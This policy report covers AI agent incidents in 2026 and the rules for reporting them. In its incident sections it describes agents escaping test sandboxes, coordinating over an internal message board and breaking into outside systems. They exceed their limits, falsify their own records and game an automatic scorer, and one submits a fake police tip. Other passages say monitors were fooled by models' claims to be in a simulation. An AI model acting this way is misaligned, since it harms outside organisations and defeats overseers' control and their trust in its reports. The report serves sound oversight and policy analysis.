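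They should also preserve the model's weights, saved versions from earlier in training, its environment, and logs that include actions the controls rejected. These records are especially important for AI because a model may behave differently the next time, so investigators can't count on reproducing the incident. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model used to help should come from a different model family, presumably because a closely related model could share the same faults.

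Before restarting, the company should rebuild the system from copies it knows are clean and test every control. It should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face records. Someone must then record the decision to restart and how much risk remains.

Recovery is harder when the incident happened during training, because the model may have learned from it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop the forbidden behaviour. Under the practices, developers should therefore use recovery methods that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

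### Reporting and its effect on preparedness

The last three practices concern people outside the company. Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if those systems were only a route to the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. They should meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which computers it got into. Companies should also inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

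A developer that followed the first seven practices would be better prepared even if it never sent a report. It would have a tested way to stop its agents, staff who had rehearsed an emergency, and records good enough to find the cause of an incident. The reporting practices mainly help other companies and the government, although a developer could learn through the channel for outsiders' reports about an escape that its own monitors had missed.

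A company can do most of this work without telling anyone, which weakens the claim that poor reporting is what leaves companies unprepared. But the practices are voluntary, so a company can also skip them and not disclose it. The agencies leave a common severity scale for future work, so two companies could rate the same incident very differently. If an authority asked companies to report when they last held a drill and whether the shutdown worked, it could tell whether they had followed the practices.

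Courts may give the practices more force. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. It also advises companies to consider having lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports to preserve legal protections. Schwarcz and colleagues found that in cybersecurity this often means less is written down, so companies could formally adopt the practices and still lose much of what an after-action report is supposed to teach them.

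### The White House's demand and the bills in Congress

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has asked for reports more forcefully. After Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government website, the task force told developers to disclose incidents "immediately" and repair any damage promptly. At its first formal meeting soon afterwards, it assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how companies should alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and similar events. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the task force also covers jailbreaks, in which a person gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Together, the two federal efforts could therefore cover agents that act alone as well as those that somebody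 has manipulated.

Only weeks earlier, CNA had found no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, so the demand appears to depend on the government's influence over the companies. That influence may be considerable, but a company can't easily tell what "immediately" means or which incidents are too small to report. Asking for immediate reports also doesn't help companies detect incidents sooner. Anthropic took more than two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and couldn't have reported it before then.

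NIST's own plans are slower. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report for November on the discussions held in May with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that agents might fail faster than people can respond, and that ordinary security tools may miss changes in a model's behaviour. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. Participants also wanted contracts to specify which company must report an incident to the others.

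NIST intends to revise its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The plan, which has no deadlines, also includes further work on logs, sharing evidence, and the conflict between keeping records for investigators and protecting the private information in them.

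Congress could turn some of this into law. In mid-September, CNA described a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Because companies would have to report attempts, the duty could apply before anyone was hurt. A separate proposal in the Senate would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions. Officials could then test preparedness more directly, without waiting for an incident. Both were still proposals at the time.

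There is a good case for federal action even with state laws in place. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with threats to national security. It also points out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of their internal models. A state agency could therefore have an early warning that never reaches the people best able to use it.

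### Should companies have to report near-misses?

The federal practices define near-misses but let companies decide whether to report them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the think tank GovAI, recommended making these reports compulsory. It also recommended that the rules cover training, evaluation and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the most serious incidents and near-misses.

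GovAI's main reason is that the existing rules did not reliably reveal the year's incidents. The public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents attacked, and the developers themselves. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below their reporting threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Under these rules, a failure that staff stop in time is even less likely than an attack on a real company to reach anyone who could learn from it.

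The Frontier Model Forum agrees that near-misses can matter for safety but thinks voluntary channels are better at finding and analysing them. Companies share sensitive information only if they trust the people receiving it, and they can lose that trust if they expect penalties or lawsuits. The Forum expects that companies would say less to both competitors and regulators if telling competitors about a near-miss also created a duty to tell a regulator. It also warns that companies would interpret a vague duty differently, which would make their reports hard to compare.

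The warning about vagueness is convincing because the federal definition of a near-miss requires only a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident, which could describe almost any weak password or badly configured test. The definition works in voluntary guidance, where a company can use its judgement, but it would be a poor basis for fines.

The argument about trust is weaker, because lawmakers could require a company to report a near-miss once it discovers one, whether or not it tells its competitors at the Forum. Lawmakers could also protect companies that report early and candidly, and GovAI recommends trying out such a "safe harbor". Aviation's long-running system for reporting near-misses is voluntary and confidential, which supports the Forum's view that people report more when they feel safe, but aviation also has compulsory accident reporting.

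The Forum's channel also seems poorly suited to many control near-misses. An agent that tries to leave its test environment with no attacker involved might count as evidence of a dangerous capability, which members have agreed to share, but the published categories don't mention failures of a developer's own containment. The arrangement covers only six companies, and in May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Outsiders can't tell whether members warned one another about the failures that became public later in the year.

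Voluntary reporting also puts candid companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. They suggest that reporting rules can reasonably cover more kinds of event when each report requires very little information, as under the state laws. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and send many of them periodically instead of during an emergency.

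A workable rule could require companies to report when an agent tried to cross a security boundary and only the last safeguard stopped it. The logs would show the attempt, so staff wouldn't have to guess what the agent intended or how much harm it might have done. Reporting could stay voluntary for weak passwords and other hazards that no agent had tried to exploit. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to be able to revise what companies report, so it could drop a type of near-miss once developers understood it well and add new types as agents found other ways to cross security boundaries.

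## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what developers noticed, when, and whom they told

OpenAI's staff saw at least three warnings in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. The warnings concerned events on OpenAI's own network that did no obvious harm to anyone outside it, so the company probably had no legal duty to report them. OpenAI described them on 26 August in a 38-page technical report, the main public record of what its staff knew and when.

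The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left off safeguards that the customer versions have and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the hacking, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

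### Three warnings and a break-in

OpenAI had its first warning around 26 May. Agents in training had started leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software, and some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed an agent using the server as a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any response at the time.

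On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents then used the server so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the message board mattered.

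Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. According to OpenAI's summary, they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and entered other organisations' systems. On 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's computers, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access to several of its computing clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

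Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI found the answer only after an alarm on 19 July about a different problem, an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

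OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours after the alarm. They blocked the test completely the next day and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had stopped all work using the research model's family, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### What OpenAI had not prepared for

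Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the warnings could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI reported the JFrog flaw within a day, following the routine software companies have long used to report security flaws to each other. It had no comparable routine for its own agents' strange behaviour, which didn't fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents. Three groups of staff saw parts of the problem, but the company had no clear rule for when such behaviour should stop a test. OpenAI is now writing one, with severity levels that trigger escalation and named people who can pause the work.

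OpenAI also lacked a quick way to stop one type of test everywhere, and is building tools to do so. Its monitoring did not yet cover some research tests. The test itself included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking the test for impossible tasks would have given the agents less reason to look for a way out.

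A reporting duty probably would not have prevented the attack. If California had required a report of the 5 July takeover, its present 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Under the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel proposed, the report would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its tests. But a first notice containing a few basic facts would not have made anyone work out what the message board was for. A rule against restarting the tests before finding the cause might have helped more. Even then, OpenAI might have blamed the software flaw, which it had already fixed.

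### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company examining what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

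METR and OpenAI give different accounts of why the agents broke in. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the answers online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, keeping the answers away from the agents would not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

METR's investigation had a narrow scope. It covered a period set by OpenAI and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR admits that, while drafting the report, it considered that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The report is good independent evidence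 of how the agents behaved, but the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand still depends on OpenAI.

### Anthropic searches its old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April.

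The tests ran in an environment built by a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed and ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real. By the time Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

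Anthropic's first account, from July, was incomplete. The company had searched about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while collecting records for METR. These showed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In its later assessment, it also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, a detail missing from the July account.

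Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. After more tests, it concluded that the models tended to dismiss good evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on until the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic regrets having taken the models' statements at face value, and says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

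A regulator who had only the July account might reasonably have thought that closing off the internet would solve the problem. The revision is good evidence for requiring a quick notice followed by a fuller report. It also shows that a quick account can mislead even when a company is trying to be open.

Outsiders still don't know whether anyone could have caught these break-ins sooner. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic's first reply had not answered whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and asked again.

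### Medicare, the police and the State Department

OpenAI also searched its old records and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it got around blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the effects as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

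OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August, but the company told nobody in the Australian government for another four weeks. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Australia evidently wasn't well prepared to receive such a report either. Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

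On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports that did not appear to include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the framework puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". Security can be a good reason to delay publication while the victim fixes a flaw, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, which needs to know about the flaw to fix it.

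Anthropic's continuing search found less serious cases in late September. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had invented a witness statement about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a Philadelphia police website. A spam filter caught the message before investigators saw it, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

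An Anthropic model had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. Hoefer describes a model that couldn't open the practice copy of a form and so found and submitted the real one.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Mitiga's co-founder, whose TechRadar article is the main account of the case, writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm it. He also counts about 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party.

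### How long it took

The table gives the dates for each incident, in 2026 unless it states another year.

| Incident | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party learned of it from the developer | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI notified EU authorities, date not public | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
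| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two of the three | Anthropic's account mentions none | 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, since the affected party was a government agency | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October to the police, 9 October to the White House | 9 October |
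| Visa forms (Anthropic) | August 2025 and May 2026, according to one report | Late September | 8 October | 8 October to the State Department, 9 October to the White House | 9 October |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Not public | Not public | Not public | Roughly four months after the event |

Some of these dates are better established than others. Nearly all the dates for Hugging Face and the three organisations that Claude entered come from the developers' reports. The Medicare dates come from press accounts of official statements and government documents, and the Philadelphia dates come from a police statement that newspapers quoted.

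The dates of the visa applications are less certain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who said that 19 were filed in August 2025 and one in May 2026, while Hoefer mentions May and August without giving a year. For Gemini, the TechRadar article gives only the month of the break-ins and the approximate delay.

The dates allow a calculation of how much time passed before each developer noticed, and how much more before it told the affected party.

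| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| Three organisations, earliest case | 85 to 114 days | At least 3 days | At least 88 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Visa forms, latest case | About 4 to 5 months | About 2 weeks | 130 to 160 days |

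The Medicare total uses the dates the Australian government announced, 18 June and 10 September. If both events are dated in Australian time, the total is 83 days, because the break-in happened early on 19 June there.

In most of these cases, the developer took far longer to discover the incident than to report it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the time between discovery and the report. With a 48-hour deadline, the Philadelphia police would have heard about the false tip after 74 days instead of 81. A duty to monitor agents while they work could have saved much more time. The Medicare case is the exception, because OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it sent an email.

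Late notice also makes it harder for the victim to investigate. According to the Mitiga co-founder, organisations typically keep their access logs for 90 days. An organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save the relevant logs when OpenAI's email about Medicare arrived. In the Gemini case, the logs could have been deleted before Google confirmed the break-ins.

### Would the rules have required a report?

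The table below applies the Californian, European and US federal definitions to the publicly known facts of the Hugging Face attack and the visa forms.

| Part of the definition | Hugging Face | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| California: access to, or changes to or removal of, a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No | No |
| California: a catastrophic risk becomes reality | No | No |
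| California: loss of control that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No |
| California: deceiving the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputable | No sign of it |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No | No |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely | No |
| EU: breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents took personal data | No sign of it |
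| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Disputable | No |
| Federal: significant uninstructed action by an agent | Yes | Disputable |
| Federal: the action compromises the operator's limits or oversight | Yes | Probably |

Whether California law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident depends on whether the agents' behaviour counts as deception. A lawyer who thought it did could point out that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but this might not apply because ExploitGym tests hacking. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

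OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the company found the agents' attempts to manipulate their records had not affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The company also found little evidence that agents had tried to fool human reviewers as well as the automatic scorer. Cheating on a test is arguably different from subverting a safety control, and the state would also have to show that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

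California officials said the attack fell below their threshold, which is probably the more natural reading of the law. But METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether the falsified records mattered, and only OpenAI had the data when it had to decide whether to report. When a reporting duty depends on such a technical question, a company can easily interpret it in its own favour, even in good faith.

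In Europe, OpenAI could not rule out a duty to report just by arguing that the rules don't cover the unreleased research model, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale, also ran code on Hugging Face's systems. It is harder to say whether stolen code and private data amount to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code is clearer, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July. The date of its notice to EU authorities isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it met that deadline.

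The attack is clearly a control incident under the federal practices, although the agencies published them three months after it. The definition covers actions by a group, and no operator or outside attacker had told the first agents to set up the message board. OpenAI's lawyers might still argue that agents who joined through the board were following instructions from other agents, but these facts make that argument weak.

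Neither California nor the EU would have required a report on the visa forms, since they caused no serious harm. If most of the forms date from August 2025, the model submitted them before California's law took effect. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a federal control incident because the model left a practice environment for a live government process. A lawyer could still question whether sending incomplete forms that nobody processed was "significant".

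The false police tip shows another problem with the federal definition. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic could therefore argue that the model had not broken any limit. If that argument succeeded, developers that gave their agents looser instructions would have fewer control incidents to report. The agencies could prevent this by also counting any action that a reasonable operator would have forbidden.

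### What the developers changed, and why

OpenAI made its first repairs in response to the incident itself. It began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July, before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and before any press coverage linked OpenAI to the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also removed the software server from the research environment and confined high-risk agents to more strongly isolated machines.

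The causes of OpenAI's broader changes are harder to separate. The company extended its monitoring to far more training and testing, and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. By then it had three reasons to be careful: it had learned how serious the failure was, the whole industry was watching, and California was investigating. OpenAI attributes the changes to lessons from the incident, but METR didn't examine the company's decisions, so no independent party has confirmed this.

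The evidence more clearly suggests that publicity prompted OpenAI's new rule on notifying victims. OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in since at least 12 August, but in September it still put cases involving other organisations on the Slow Track. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly criticised the delay. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he also said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI may already have been planning some of these measures, but it announced the new rule only after the criticism.

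Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations because another company had disclosed an incident. Before restarting them, it added a system that watches for escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new rules requiring outside testers to check that a test is properly sealed and its tasks are solvable. In October, after finding the police tip and the visa forms, Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during training tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

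Some of these repairs still have gaps. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the earlier incidents, the monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A second type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic began its largest transfer of staff in early April, before the July incidents. It started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers also switched to safeguards and security. It cited the growing abilities of its models and its expanding use of agents. Also in April, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These steps support the argument that developers will prepare for severe risks without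 a legal duty to report failures.

It also shows the weakness of letting the company decide where to look. Anthropic acknowledges that the April effort missed evaluations, especially those run by partners. The earliest break-in found in its first review happened that month. Routine reporting by other developers might have drawn attention to the danger of poorly isolated tests, but nobody had yet disclosed a comparable case.

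No developer has publicly attributed any of these changes to a reporting duty, but the legal rules may have had some influence. OpenAI already had an incident response plan partly because of California's requirements, and it presumably notified EU authorities with its European obligations in mind. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure can't have prompted Anthropic's October report, because Anthropic contacted the government first. But Anthropic may have expected such a demand, since the White House had just set up its task force.

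The clearest effect of disclosure was to prompt searches for other incidents. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had gone public, and the review eventually found most of Anthropic's known cases. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a similar search after the Hugging Face attack. This is good evidence that developers can learn from each other's reports, but it doesn't show that they need a law to make them publish. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and called in law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have gone public, or whether Anthropic would have searched its records, if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack.

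Legal risk may also have limited what the public learned. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, and the security firm CrowdStrike assisted them as an expert in the investigation, the kind of arrangement that worried Schwarcz and colleagues. This didn't stop OpenAI from publishing a long and often embarrassing account, but CrowdStrike's own findings remain private, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI's account omits.

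## How complete and reliable developers' published safety reports are

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's precautions comes from the company's own documents, mainly its safety framework and system cards. Two projects regularly compare what companies publish. A team of university researchers measures how much each company discloses about its models, and the Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade how well each company manages risk. Their results show fairly well what companies disclose, but are much weaker evidence of whether California's law changed those disclosures.

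### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can support many products, so the index includes some companies that don't develop frontier models. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed both to measure what companies shared and to encourage them to share more.

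The researchers give a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it adequately discloses. About a third concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Others concern the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and the rest cover how people use the model and how the company responds to misuse. In 2025, two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or publish more information.

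The following table uses results from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and from the two earlier editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven of the companies, and the researchers for the other six |

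The lowest score was 12 in 2023 and 14 in 2025. No company scored that low in 2024.

### Why the average rose and then fell

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. On average, each company then published new information on 16.6 items. Some of it was valuable, such as how much computing power the company used in training. Other answers revealed little, such as a company's statement that it hadn't used human workers to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index helped to improve transparency, which seems right, since companies published much of this information only because the researchers asked for it.

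The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. They added 55 new items, adapted 36 from the earlier editions and kept only nine unchanged. They also raised the standard for some items. For example, they no longer accept a description of a model's abilities as broad as "text generation".

The group of companies changed as well. Five companies or projects from the 2024 edition were missing in 2025, and four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without the newcomers, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half the fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

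Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Amazon, Anthropic and Google were scored on the same new items and lost only two to six points each, so the stricter test is unlikely to explain all of Meta's and Mistral's drops.

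### What companies leave out about risk

A company's total score is a weak measure of its preparedness for severe harm. IBM holds the record with 95 points, but for a small model that it says cost about $10 million to build. Only ten of the 100 items deal directly with the model's risks and safeguards. The details of those items, and of a few related ones, are more useful than the total.

| What the company disclosed in 2025 | Companies, out of 13 |
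|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| Security measures against theft of the model's weights | 8 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders can reproduce | 1 |
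| How far its training data overlaps with its tests | 0 |

Nearly every company published tests of its model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI adequately reported risk tests when they released their models. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results on ability tests help sell a model, whereas evidence of danger could help someone sue the company. This explanation fits what Schwarcz and colleagues found about lawyers in cybersecurity.

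The missing information about training data matters because the data may include the answers to a test. OpenAI recognised this problem with Astra and built a new test. If a company neither does this nor discloses the overlap, readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorisation. The same problem affects safety tests, since a model trained on a set of dangerous requests might refuse those and still answer new ones.

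Companies disclose more about how they protect model weights than they used to. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to secure their weights. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were doing so. The 2025 index found adequate information at eight of its 13 companies, partly because some disclosed it for the index. The two studies cover different companies, so they don't give a precise measure of the trend, but they show that companies can respond to a specific request with information they hadn't published after making a general promise.

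The wide range of scores also suggests that companies have considerable choice in how much they publish. Some published almost everything the researchers asked for, while others with similar technology published very little. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a law could raise the minimum considerably without requiring anything technically difficult. However, IBM can publish details of a small model more safely than OpenAI can publish details of Astra.

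### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices as well as on what they disclose. Seven experts assessed nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The Institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and five companies also answered a questionnaire. The experts decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence and gave grades from A to F, which the Institute averaged.

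Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company received an A in any area.

The index reviews companies' safety frameworks using criteria from the research organisation SaferAI. Experts assessed how each company identifies risks, turns its risk limits into measurable thresholds, reduces the risks, and decides who is responsible. Anthropic did best with a B-, while DeepSeek and Mistral received Fs. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. California's law allows these gaps because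 it sets no minimum standard for a framework.

An advantage of this method is that experts can recognise a long but unconvincing document. But readers can't see how much the experts disagreed, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The Institute also campaigns on AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect that. For example, one of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's own questionnaire.

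Mistral told AFP that the index didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, so it can't monitor every user as closely as a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Its objection may be fair for some of the grades, but Mistral could still publish a full safety framework, as the Institute recommended.

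### Before and after California's law

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) came out a month before California's law took effect, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The table shows the grades from December 2025 and July 2026 in the three areas closest to the law's requirements.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
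| Anthropic | B to C+ | C+ to B- | A- to B+ |
| OpenAI | B to C+ | C+ to C+ | B to B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ to C+ | C+ to C | C to B- |
| Meta | D to D+ | D+ to C- | D- to D+ |
| xAI | D to D- | D+ to D | C to D |
| Z.ai | D+ to F | D- to D- | C- to D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D to F | F to D- | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | D to F | F to F | C- to D- |

Meta improved in all three areas, xAI got worse in all three, and the leading companies had mixed results, so these grades don't show a general improvement.

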